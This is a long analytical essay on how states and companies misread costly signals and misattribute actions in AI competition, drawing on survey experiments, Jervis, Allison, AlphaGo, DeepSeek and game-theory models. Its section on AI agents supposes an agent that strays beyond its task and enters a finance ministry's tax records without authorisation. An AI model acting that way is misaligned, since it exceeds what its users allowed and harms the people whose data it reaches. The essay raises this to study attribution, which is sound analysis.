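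A sunk cost of 2 thus failed to impress receivers in both the games and the survey. In the games, that cost was enough to separate the types, so a receiver who had worked out the equilibrium should have responded to it. Receivers may instead have judged whether the cost looked big. In a seminar abstract, Quek describes credibility as a logistic function of sunk cost, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The pattern held when Quek repeated the experiment in China. For tied hands, Quek writes in the abstract that credibility starts to rise at low costs, which fits poorly with the fall from 4.45 to 4.18 in the table.

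All four threats in the costless column cost X nothing, so a consistent observer should have rated them alike, yet the averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread of 1.34 is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost or of tightly tied hands. Quek assigned people to the four groups at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Perhaps people who read that X would face "a cost of 0" for breaking its word noticed the mention of a penalty more than its size.

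Receivers can also respond to a sender's effort when it carries no information. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took senders different amounts of effort to make. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say that such promises were more reliable, so their trust can't have come simply from an inference about the sender's type. They may have felt that effort deserved something in return.

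A receiver may also care whether the sender understood the cost. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023), in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, argue that people discount a threat from a leader who seems not to have thought through what it might cost. They discuss President Obama's 2012 statement that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". The remark was reportedly unscripted and followed a series of rushed meetings. When the Syrian government used the weapons, Obama chose a diplomatic solution over force. So far their only evidence is a pilot experiment, which gave suggestive support. If they are right, a sender who knowingly accepts a cost of 10 but appears hurried or inexperienced may get credit for much less.

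### The same gesture before different observers

Receivers also differ among themselves. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least. The signals therefore drove opinions further apart, whereas the standard theory predicts that they would converge. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that suits their existing outlook and find fault with the rest.

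A rival's concession can widen a disagreement between two officials about whether that rival is restrained. For example, one official might start out 60% sure that the rival is restrained and the other 30% sure, while both think a restrained rival would make the concession with probability 0.9. The trusting official thinks a hostile rival would do so with probability 0.3. The suspicious official expects hostile rivals to make concessions as a trick, and puts the probability at 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the trusting official should now be 82% sure and the suspicious one 33% sure, so the gap has widened from 30 to 49 percentage points.

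Neither official has broken Bayes' rule, and a rationalist could say that polarisation alone does not prove bias. The suspicious official may have good historical reasons for the figure of 0.8, but the reasoning is biased if the official chose it to protect an opinion. Either way, the result for the sender is much the same, because the concession has persuaded only the official who was already less suspicious.

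The pattern also appears among leaders. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved these leaders and the public thought a sender was. But the leaders varied a great deal in how credible they found the signals, and this variation followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

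A sender's reputation can matter as much as what it gives up. In two survey experiments in April and May 2021, respondents in the United States read about a Russian leader who closes military bases in the Arctic in 2027 and says he hopes to find common ground with the United States. Some read that he had a reputation for favouring military solutions (a hawk), and others that he favoured diplomacy (a dove). In some versions he closed one base, and in others he closed most of them. Respondents then said whether their president should close American bases in return.

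In the experiment where the United States was the stronger side in the Arctic, with 2,186 respondents, about 30% wanted to reciprocate when a hawkish leader closed one base. When a dovish leader did the same, support for reciprocating was 16 percentage points higher, and respondents were 31 points more likely to think he wanted peace. The dove's advantage in support was still 12 points when the leader closed five of his seven bases, even though one would expect a larger sacrifice to help the hawk catch up, since observers have more to learn about him. The decrease from 16 to 12 points was not statistically significant.

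Russia was the stronger side in the other experiment, which had 2,389 respondents. Respondents again judged the dove more sincere, by 31 points, but this raised support for reciprocating the closure of one base by less than 3 points. Russia still had more bases than the United States, and few respondents wanted the United States to close any.

When the leader closed seven of his nine bases instead, overall support rose from 18% to 44%. In the experiment with a stronger United States, closing five of seven had raised it only from 37% to 45%. Russia gave up a roughly similar share of its bases in both cases (78% and 71%), but the closures reversed the local balance only where Russia had started out ahead. Respondents may have judged the gesture more by what it did for American security than by how much Russia gave up.

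Negativity bias is a tendency to give bad news more weight than equally informative good news. This bias would make mixed signals alarming. An observer might think there is a 30% chance that a rival is hostile, then see one act that is twice as likely from a hostile rival and another that is twice as likely from a restrained one. The two acts should cancel out and leave the estimate at 30%. If the observer counts the bad news twice, the estimate rises to 46%, and after three such pairs it reaches 77%.

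The Arctic experiments cannot test for this bias, because every respondent read about a friendly gesture. The bias also differs from motivated scepticism, which leads trusting observers who want to keep their outlook to explain away bad news. A negativity bias would push both trusting and suspicious observers toward alarm. A company or government deciding whether to make a conciliatory gesture would want to know which tendency is stronger in its audience.

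### From survey respondents to governments

The Knesset study is the best reason to think that these results apply to people in power, since both leaders and the public responded to costly signals. In the Arctic experiments, respondents who resembled political elites in education, income and similar traits also reacted much like everyone else. Holding office does not seem to make people less prone to common errors of choice, either. In experimental decision tasks, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to these errors as other people, and more inclined to escalate a commitment after incurring sunk costs.

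That last result also complicates the theory. In the standard account, a sunk cost does not affect what the sender does later. But if politicians tend to persist with a failing course because they have already spent money on it, a state that has spent heavily on a threat may be more likely to carry it out. A receiver would then be right to take the spending seriously for that reason.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the effect sizes carry over to governments. A respondent spends a few minutes alone with an invented crisis, while a government has intelligence reports, rival departments and years of experience with the same adversary. This could make a government less dependent on reputation, or give it firmer prejudices than any respondent has. Quek also removed the countries' names, history and relative strength to isolate the effect of cost, but real governments know all of these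 things about one another.

Pure signals may hardly exist outside the laboratory. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve*, Quek and Altman (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear cases. They argue that states prefer to spend resources on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war. Evidence for audience costs is also weaker in history than in surveys. Quek cites Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

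Most of these experiments also concern threats, but much of the signalling about AI is meant to reassure, which is probably harder. The gestures that would convince a rival often leave the sender more vulnerable, so even a sincere government hesitates to make them and may offer smaller ones, which a bluffer can copy. The receiver may also be unsure which issue a gesture is about. A country that slows its AI programme might be showing restraint toward its rival or just worrying about accidents at home.

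The survey designs leave out the problem in the 5-and-12 example. Quek told respondents that the cost was 0, 2 or 10, and everyone used the same scale. A foreign ministry gets no such number when a company delays a model. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a cost they know, and leave out any additional error from estimating it.

### A company and its own government

The cost can be hard to estimate even within one country. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over usage limits, a developer's restrictions on how customers may use its models. A developer in such a dispute would count the contract it might lose, any other business the government could influence, and its standing with employees and customers. A defence ministry would be more likely to count the capability it might lack in a war and the precedent of letting a supplier decide how it may use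 a tool.

Either error from the 5-and-12 example could occur here. Suppose that holding to a limit costs a developer 10. Officials who see only that the contract is a small share of the developer's revenue might estimate the cost at 3, conclude that the developer is posturing, and push harder because they expect it to give way. Or suppose the limit is a standard term that costs the developer 1 to include. Officials might estimate the cost at 8, read the term as a deliberate claim to a veto over military decisions, and respond to a challenge the developer did not intend.

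Telling whether either error occurred requires knowing what each side believed about the other's costs at the time. Public statements are poor evidence of those beliefs because parties to a negotiation have reasons to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them. Foreign observers can still learn from an open quarrel that the company's decisions are not simply the government's.

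## Agencies, companies and AI agents taken for one state

Open quarrels like the one between Anthropic and the Defense Department are rare. More often, an observer abroad sees a new model, a weapons order or a network intrusion and has to work out who was responsible and whether anyone intended it. A wrong answer misdirects the analysis that follows. For example, a foreign ministry that wrongly believes a government ordered a company's product launch will ask what the government stood to gain. However carefully the ministry answers that question, it will learn nothing about the government's intentions.

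### Why rivals look more united than they are

In a 1968 series of hypotheses about misperception, Jervis proposed that governments see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They underestimate how much of a rival's policy comes from bargaining between offices, internal misunderstandings, and subordinates who ignore their instructions. This is partly because officials see only the finished policy of a foreign government, so they look for a plan that would explain it, although they know that no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

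One of his examples is the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments tried to settle it, but their agents in Samoa behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were obeying orders, and so became more suspicious of the other government.

Governments also tend to mistake the position of a rival's foreign ministry for that of its whole government, because they get most of their information about the rival's policies from that ministry. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the Japanese foreign minister, who was in the minority that favoured intervening without that consent.

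Jervis developed these ideas in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he also argued that governments exaggerate their own place in a rival's thinking. They credit their own influence when the rival does something they welcome, and tend to conclude that it meant to hurt them when its actions do them harm. For example, a company's price cut may look like an attack on foreign competitors when the company was mainly worried about a domestic one.

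These hypotheses rest largely on historical cases, and Jervis did not count how often governments judged a rival's unity correctly. Governments can also underestimate a rival's unity. A government that badly wants an agreement may blame a rival's deliberate provocation on hardliners and keep negotiating with "moderates" who approved it.

Allison (1968) argues in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that most analysts treat a nation as a single decision-maker without noticing that they are making an assumption. They then infer from the nation's action what goal it must have had. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed a system for shooting down ballistic missiles while its relations with the United States were improving, and the American president called this a paradox. The two policies are paradoxical only if one assumes that a single actor chose both for one purpose.

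Allison proposes two other ways to explain what governments do. One treats an act as the output of a large organisation following its standard procedures, so its past routines are the best guide to what it does now. The other treats an act as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things. He compares the foreign analyst to someone who sees chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. The viewer will assume one player with a strategy, but after several games might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine.

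How an observer explains an act can matter more than the act itself. Suppose a government offers talks on limiting military AI in the same month that its navy orders thousands of AI-guided drones, and an observer starts out 30% sure that this government is hostile. If the observer assumes that one leader planned both, the offer looks like cover for the order. The observer might then expect a hostile government to do both with probability 0.5 and a restrained one with probability 0.1, which raises its estimate of hostility to 68%. But if it assumes that the navy was spending a budget settled three years earlier and that the diplomats knew nothing about the order, it would expect both acts from a restrained government almost as often as from a hostile one. If those probabilities are 0.3 for a restrained government and 0.4 for a hostile one, the estimate rises only to 36%.

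Allison's alternatives are hard to apply from abroad, where an observer may not know the navy's procedures or who argued with whom. He grants that treating nations as rational individuals is a useful shorthand for many purposes. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein contends that the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

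A rationalist can also object that leaders are responsible for what their agencies do. This is true once the leaders know about it. If they learn that the navy's order has wrecked the talks and let the order stand, they have made a choice, much like a sender who continues after discovering an unforeseen cost. But the order is still poor evidence of what the leaders wanted when the navy placed it.

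### Which evidence each reader trusts

The observing government is also made up of different groups, which may judge a rival by different indicators. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studies how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. She finds that leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and on whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence services relied on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. She calls this selective attention.

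An older experiment that Jervis cites found something similar in business. Experimenters gave executives from departments such as sales, accounting and production the same data about a hypothetical company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The executives' answers still heavily reflected their own departments.

Selective attention affects attribution because different indicators point to different actors. A president who has just had a friendly meeting with a rival leader may blame a hostile act on one of that leader's subordinates. An intelligence service that counts weapons might also count advanced chips, and so include a commercial data centre in its estimate of the rival's military strength. Both may understand the evidence they look at, but the president is judging what a particular person wants, while the intelligence service is judging what a country could do.

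Software could make this selectivity harder to notice. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* reports Yarhi-Milo's warning that simplified models of reality can draw attention to indicators that make sense within a dataset but are misleading or irrelevant outside it. For example, if an intelligence service trains a warning system on past military build-ups, the system may flag a company for buying generators and hiring guards because armies did the same in those build-ups.

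### AlphaGo as seen from Beijing

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. DeepMind, which built it, was a London company with an American parent. The Chinese military nevertheless studied the match closely. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars and symposiums held by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose strategists saw the result as a turning point. They thought Go required analysis and strategy comparable to those of war, and concluded that AI could play an integral part in command decisions. Kania notes that this influence on the PLA's modernisation came from a game, whereas such influences had traditionally come from other countries' wars.

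Google hosted further matches in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017, where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's leading player. Google had withdrawn from China in 2010 over censorship and cyber espionage, and some people saw the event as an attempt to build goodwill for a return. If so, the intended audience was the Chinese public and the officials who controlled access to the market. The officials were not very receptive, since censors banned live broadcasts of the match. PLA strategists were a separate audience, and Google had little apparent reason to want to show them AI's military value.

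Patell and Guest's evidence that Chinese military researchers linked DeepMind with American state power comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. Xiao tested whether AlphaGo changed what the PLA wrote about, using a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and the synthetic control method. This method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that the event did not affect. The difference between the estimate and what happened is the event's apparent effect. Xiao found a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI and calls AlphaGo's release a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

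The increase alone doesn't show that the PLA mistook a company for a state. AlphaGo showed both that the technology worked and that an American-owned organisation had it. If a Chinese program had beaten Lee Sedol, it would have shown only the first, and the PLA might still have published a great deal about it. Much of what Kania reports concerns the technology. The evidence that the PLA also drew conclusions about the United States comes from Xiao's qualitative analysis, which supports the hypothesis that the Chinese military used DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power.

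If the PLA took this to mean that Washington had directed DeepMind's work, it was almost certainly wrong. It could reasonably have concluded that the United States could probably obtain similar abilities, because a government can buy from a company it does not control. Even this was uncertain at the time, since Google decided in 2018, after employee protests, not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

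The inference has become safer since then. Patell and Guest cite the Defense Department's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as proof that the government wants these companies' AI for military use. They also expect the government may become more closely involved with AI companies. A Chinese analyst who exaggerated these ties in 2016 might therefore feel vindicated, although the later contracts are no evidence that the belief was justified at the time.

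### DeepSeek as seen from Washington

American officials faced a similar problem in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on sale. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model it built R1 on, at about $5.6 million, which covered one training run at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

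President Trump called the DeepSeek release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In an April 2025 report, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek as a tool the party used for spying and getting around American export controls. Trump treated the company mainly as a competitor, while the committee treated it as part of the state.

How an American official interprets DeepSeek's reported training cost depends on who the official thinks was behind the announcement. An official who thinks it was Beijing could take the figure, if true, as a boast that export controls had failed or, if false, as an attempt to frighten investors away from American companies or to hide smuggled chips. Either way, the official would see a strategy aimed at the United States. But engineers often report the computing time of a training run for other engineers. If DeepSeek was doing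 the same, the official can learn something from the figure about the company's efficiency but very little about what the Chinese government wants.

Prices can easily be misread in the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems and describes their prices as designed to undercut American competitors. The prices may well have that purpose, but they also undercut other Chinese companies. DeepSeek set off a price war among those companies in May 2024, months before most Americans had heard of it. Jervis's point about targets applies here, since an American reader will notice the harm to American companies first.

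The report also says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Even if this is accurate, the party does not always want the same thing from AI companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that control and growth have been competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance between them has changed with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. A company might therefore have considerable freedom when Beijing worries about falling behind, and much less when Beijing feels secure.

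### When suspicion is reasonable

How much a company's behaviour reveals about its government depends on how likely it is that the government directed it. Let $s$ be that probability. Suppose a hostile government would direct its companies to release powerful models cheaply with probability 0.9 and a restrained one with probability 0.3, while a company deciding for itself would do so with probability 0.6 whatever its government is like. Then

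$$P(A \mid \text{hostile}) = 0.9s + 0.6(1-s), \qquad P(A \mid \text{restrained}) = 0.3s + 0.6(1-s).$$

An observer who sees a 30% chance that the government is hostile, and is certain that it decides everything ($s = 1$), will raise that estimate to 56% after a cheap release. The estimate rises to 42% at $s = 0.5$ and 32% at $s = 0.1$, and stays at 30% if the company always decides for itself. Two observers with the same opinion of Beijing can thus draw different conclusions from a release because they disagree about how Chinese companies work.

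Kot's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, centres on dual-use distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's military applications of a technology from its civilian ones. Low distinguishability worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. A state that cannot rule out a military purpose will take precautions against one.

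Earlier work focused on the technology. Kot adds two features of the country that has it. The first, state-business relations, is how far private interests are subordinate to the state's aims. The second, civil-military integration, is how far the civilian and military industrial bases benefit each other. The table lists these as questions an observer could ask about an AI company.

| Source of doubt | Question for the observer | Suspicion has a better basis when |
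|---|---|---|
| The technology | How hard would it be to adapt the company's model for military use? | Adaptation is quick and cheap |
| State-business relations | Could the government make the company cooperate? | The company has little power to refuse |
| Civil-military integration | Would the armed forces benefit without giving any special order? | Civilian and military organisations share suppliers, research and staff |

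The technology behind the most capable AI models gives other states little reassurance that its use is civilian. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) explains that foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets and can be adapted to many tasks, are easier to move from civilian to military work than narrower systems. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield, and computing power used for climate research could run military simulations instead. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, thinks computing power is still the most promising way to distinguish civilian from military projects before a model exists, because data and algorithms are even harder to tell apart by purpose. A slow conversion to military use also gives other states more chance to notice it.

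If the technology is ambiguous everywhere, something else must explain differences in suspicion, and Kot's two additions help explain them. They also distinguish whether a government controls a company from whether the company's work serves the army, which are easy to confuse. A company may have the legal right to refuse its government and still sell to the army because the army pays well. Another may be controlled by the government but make nothing that an army wants.

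Kot tests the idea on American controls over exports to China. Since the 1990s the United States had tried to approve sales for civilian uses and block those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As the Chinese state, private companies and the armed forces became harder to tell apart, American officials found it harder to separate the two kinds of sale and moved to restrictions on the whole country. In Kot's account, President Xi Jinping's policy of integrating different parts of society for national security added to the ambiguity.

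This account helps explain American suspicion but does not show that every suspicion was correct. Kot warns that a single case limits how far the theory can be generalized, and that contrasting a liberal American economy with Chinese state capitalism risks a false dichotomy. If American officials already saw China as a threat, that fear could have produced both the tighter controls and the belief that Chinese companies were indistinguishable from the state. Kot leaves the possibility of such a spurious relationship to further research.

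### When the links are real

Chinese companies do supply the Chinese military, which is the strongest evidence against treating all this as misperception. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, though many had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly. American export controls and sanctions named only 8% of the suppliers, or about 22.

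More recent evidence suggests the same. A Reuters review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers, published in the Taipei Times (2025), describes a November 2024 tender in which the PLA sought AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone fulfilled the tender, but images in Chinese state media had already shown armed robot dogs made by the company Unitree in military drills.

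In the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, PLA experts describe plans to build DeepSeek's models into the whole chain from surveillance to command. They value DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power, so advanced reasoning can run on Chinese chips that are less capable than the best foreign ones. An American analyst would be badly wrong to dismiss DeepSeek's military importance because it is a private company.

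The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models is good evidence that the company's progress adds to Chinese military power, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek released R1 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA or a foreign army can use them without the company's help.

CSET's finding that most of the PLA's AI suppliers are private companies is also easy to misread as meaning that most private AI companies supply the PLA. If China had 4,000 AI companies and all 273 suppliers were among them, a company picked at random would have about a 7% chance of being a supplier. The chance is probably higher for a leading developer, because an army is more likely to want its products, but the number of suppliers doesn't show how much higher.

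Officials might still have good reason to act as if the links existed. Jervis points out that governments must consider how much harm each error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company would pass a technology to a rival's army. Allowing a sale would do 50 units of harm if the company passed the technology on, while blocking the sale would do 8 units, in lost trade and ill will, if the company would not have done so. The expected harm is 10 units from allowing the sale and 6.4 from blocking it, so the official should block it even though the company is probably harmless.

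Problems start when people on either side mistake the precaution for a finding. The company's government may conclude that the official regards all the country's businesses as military targets. The official's successor, finding the company on a blacklist, may assume that someone once had proof. The listing shows only that the chance was considered worth guarding against, and that chance could have been only 20%.

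Governments can also act on these beliefs with force. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites press coverage of an Iranian warning that American technology companies and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, would be targets on 1 April. A government may threaten a company because it regards the company as part of an enemy's strength, even if it does not believe the company takes orders from anyone. The company's staff are then little safer if the company is merely useful to a state than if the state controls it.

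### When an AI agent did it

AI agents, which can act through software as well as answer questions, complicate attribution further. Suppose a finance ministry discovers that an agent has gained access to its tax records from servers in a rival country. The rival's intelligence service may have sent it, but a criminal could also have rented the servers, or a company could have been testing an agent that went beyond its task. The person who gave the instructions might even live in the ministry's own country and use a foreign company's model.

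Investigators therefore have to establish separately where the agent ran, who made the model, who was using it and what that person had asked it to do. If nobody asked for the intrusion, nobody intended it, although the user or the developer may have been negligent.

Skill used to be a useful clue that a state was behind an intrusion, because few other organisations had the resources for sophisticated intrusions. Suppose that 80% of the skilled intrusions a ministry detected in the past came from foreign states. If those states and the other earlier sources remain as active as before, but AI agents acting without authorisation now cause as many skilled intrusions as all of them together, the share from states falls to 40%. An analyst who still uses the old figure will blame states twice as often as the evidence warrants.

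People may be slow to accept that nobody intended an intrusion. Just Security's article argues that humans have an evolved tendency to assume intention where none exists, and that complex AI systems blur authority and responsibility. Operators, designers and regulators merge into a collective agent called "AI", which is hard to hold accountable. An angry government is likely to look for someone it can hold accountable, and the government of the country where the agent was running is an obvious candidate.

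Admitting that a machine made the mistake may not calm the victim either. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg tested how national security experts respond to human and AI errors in a crisis. According to Just Security's summary of the research, experts may be more forgiving, and less inclined to escalate, when a human rather than an AI-directed system makes an error such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. They seem to want to retaliate mostly to punish the rival for "delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

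On this account, the experts could accept that nobody had ordered the killing and still blame the rival for deploying a system that might kill without an order. This is a judgement about negligence, and better attribution would not necessarily change it. Better attribution could even make retaliation more likely, if the victim had assumed that a human fired and investigators showed that software did.

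The result may not carry over to a company's agent that reads files it should not have read, because nobody dies and the company's government has not delegated anything. But a victim who believes that the company and the government are one actor could still blame the government both for what the agent did and for delegating the task to it.

The experiment implies that if a rival punishes machine errors more severely than human ones, a government disguising a deliberate attack should prefer to blame a human. Blaming a software malfunction then becomes somewhat more believable, because that excuse brings harsher punishment. This holds only when both excuses are available. If an intrusion happens too fast for a human operator, a guilty government also has to blame the software.

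The timing of an admission can be more informative. Suppose the ministry in the tax example thinks there is a 40% chance that a state was behind any given intrusion. Before the ministry has noticed anything, a foreign company reports that one of its agents entered the records during a test. The probability of such a report might be 0.02 if a state was spying and 0.5 if a company's agent had strayed, so the ministry should lower its estimate of state involvement to about 3%. A spying state has much more reason to arrange a report after the ministry has found the intrusion and complained. If the probabilities are then 0.3 for a spying state and 0.8 for an innocent company, the chance of state involvement is still 20%.

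These figures assume that the ministry regards the company as a separate source. If the ministry thinks the company says whatever its government wants, it will suspect that even an early report is meant to hide something worse.

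## How a misreading leads to escalation

A ministry that suspects the worst still has to choose a response, and the dispute escalates if that response crosses a line the other side considers important. Strategists distinguish three kinds of escalation by what the responsible government intended. Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in authority chose, such as a software fault that sends a drone over a border. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the government did not expect the other side to see as escalatory, such as flying a drone along what it believes is its own side of a disputed border. In deliberate escalation, the government knows its act crosses a line and wants it to.

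People on the ground see the same drone in all three cases, so a misreading can turn one kind of escalation into another. A country that mistakes a malfunction for an intrusion may shoot down the next drone it sees and consider this a proportionate reply. The drone's owner sees an unprovoked attack and may escalate deliberately.

Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. He blames major wars largely on bad decisions by clever leaders with fairly good information. Misreading can still lead to war on this account, because a leader may choose war on the basis of a false belief. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about the pace of AI progress matters more for stability than the actual pace.

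### The security dilemma and the spiral

John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each acquires power for its own safety and the others respond by acquiring more, even if none of them wants to attack. The dilemma doesn't require a mistake, because a government can correctly believe that its neighbour is peaceful today and still worry about what a later government there would do with the same weapons.

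The spiral model in Jervis's 1976 book explains how misperception can cause escalation. A government takes a precaution that it knows is defensive, and assumes that its rival knows this too. But the rival is frightened and takes a precaution of its own. Since the first government thinks the rival has nothing to fear, it concludes that the rival must have aggressive plans. It then takes a further precaution, which the rival misreads in the same way.

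Technology affects how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis argued in 1978 that it is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kot's work on dual-use technology concerns the second condition. Whether AI meets the first is disputed. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claims that AI generally favours the attacker. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an AI able to find new ways into an enemy's networks could also find and close the holes in its owner's. He thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have such systems.

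Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, which assumes that the rival is aggressive. Such a rival tests its opponents and takes each concession as a sign that they will give way again, so the danger is too much reassurance. The two models therefore lead to opposite advice about the same act. Jervis thought that they differed mainly in their assumptions about what the rival wants, and that each was right about some rivals.

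A government that doesn't know whether its rival is aggressive has to weigh the harm of getting tough with a harmless rival against the harm of failing to get tough with an aggressive one. If getting tough becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival is aggressive passes 25%, one misread act that raises the government's estimate from 20% to 30% is enough to change its policy. If the rival was harmless, the new pressure will frighten it, and its reaction will seem to confirm the higher estimate.

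### How mistrust grows between rational states

The governments Jervis describes make a psychological mistake, but mistrust can also grow without one. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates only if its trust exceeds a threshold that depends on how much it stands to gain or lose.

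To see how this works, take a state that wants only to be safe. It values mutual restraint at 4, arming while its rival holds back at 3, mutual arming at 2, and holding back while its rival arms at 0. If it expects its rival to hold back with probability $t$, it should hold back too when

$$4t \geq 3t + 2(1-t), \quad \text{which means} \quad t \geq \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose this state is initially 70% sure that its rival also wants only safety, and that such a rival would hold back. This level of trust is just above the threshold for the state to hold back too. It then learns that the rival has expanded a military AI laboratory, a step it expects from a safety-seeking rival with probability 0.5 and from a hostile one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, its trust falls to 62.5%, which is below the threshold, so it arms. If the rival began with the same beliefs and saw a similar step, it arms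 as well, even though both states wanted mutual restraint and neither made an error.

The state's trust drops much further if it makes the mistake in Jervis's spiral and is sure that nobody could fear it. It might then give a safety-seeking rival only a 10% chance of expanding the laboratory, and its trust would fall from 70% to 25%.

Kydd's account is also somewhat reassuring, because rational beliefs tend to move toward the truth. In the example, a state that sees no expansion becomes 79.5% sure that its rival wants only safety. A rival that does want only safety still expands the laboratory half the time, so the state's trust after looking averages 71%, slightly above the 70% it started with. Kydd concludes that lasting mistrust between states is some evidence that at least one of them has hostile aims.

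This result depends on the observer having the right probabilities. With the mistaken figure of 0.1, trust in the same harmless rival rises to 87.5% when it does nothing and falls to 25% when it expands, for an average of about 56%. The observer's trust therefore falls on average, even though the rival is harmless. Kydd's argument is a good answer to the claim that spirals are everywhere, but it is weaker where governments know little about why their rivals act, as with AI companies.

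Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they believe others will. If this is right, false beliefs about a rival's plans could start a race that neither side wanted.

### Errors in repeated play

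A prisoner's dilemma is harsher than a trust dilemma, because each side does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. In the version Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments around 1980, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

The winning program, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who always see each other's moves correctly cooperate in every round and average 3 points per round.

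Now suppose each player misreads 5% of the other's moves, at random and in either direction. If A mistakes B's cooperation for defection, A defects in the next round. B retaliates in the round after that, when A has gone back to cooperating. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another error, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start them both defecting at the same time.

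Write $p$ for the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. In the next round, the other player cooperates after reading cooperation correctly or after misreading defection, so the probability becomes $0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$. In the long run it stops changing:

$$p = 0.95p + 0.05(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each of the four combinations of moves also occurs a quarter of the time. The reason is that copying with equal errors in both directions shuffles the combinations without favouring any of them. A player's average score is therefore

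$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

The error rate affects only how quickly cooperation decays. At 5%, players cooperate 67% of the time after ten rounds of copying and 56% after twenty. At 1%, the decline takes about five times as long, but cooperation still ends at 50%.

Forgiveness prevents most of this damage. Suppose each player ignores a third of the defections it perceives. After a cooperative move, the other player now cooperates with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.967$. After a defection, it cooperates with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.367$. In the long run,

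$$p = 0.967p + 0.367(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.92.$$

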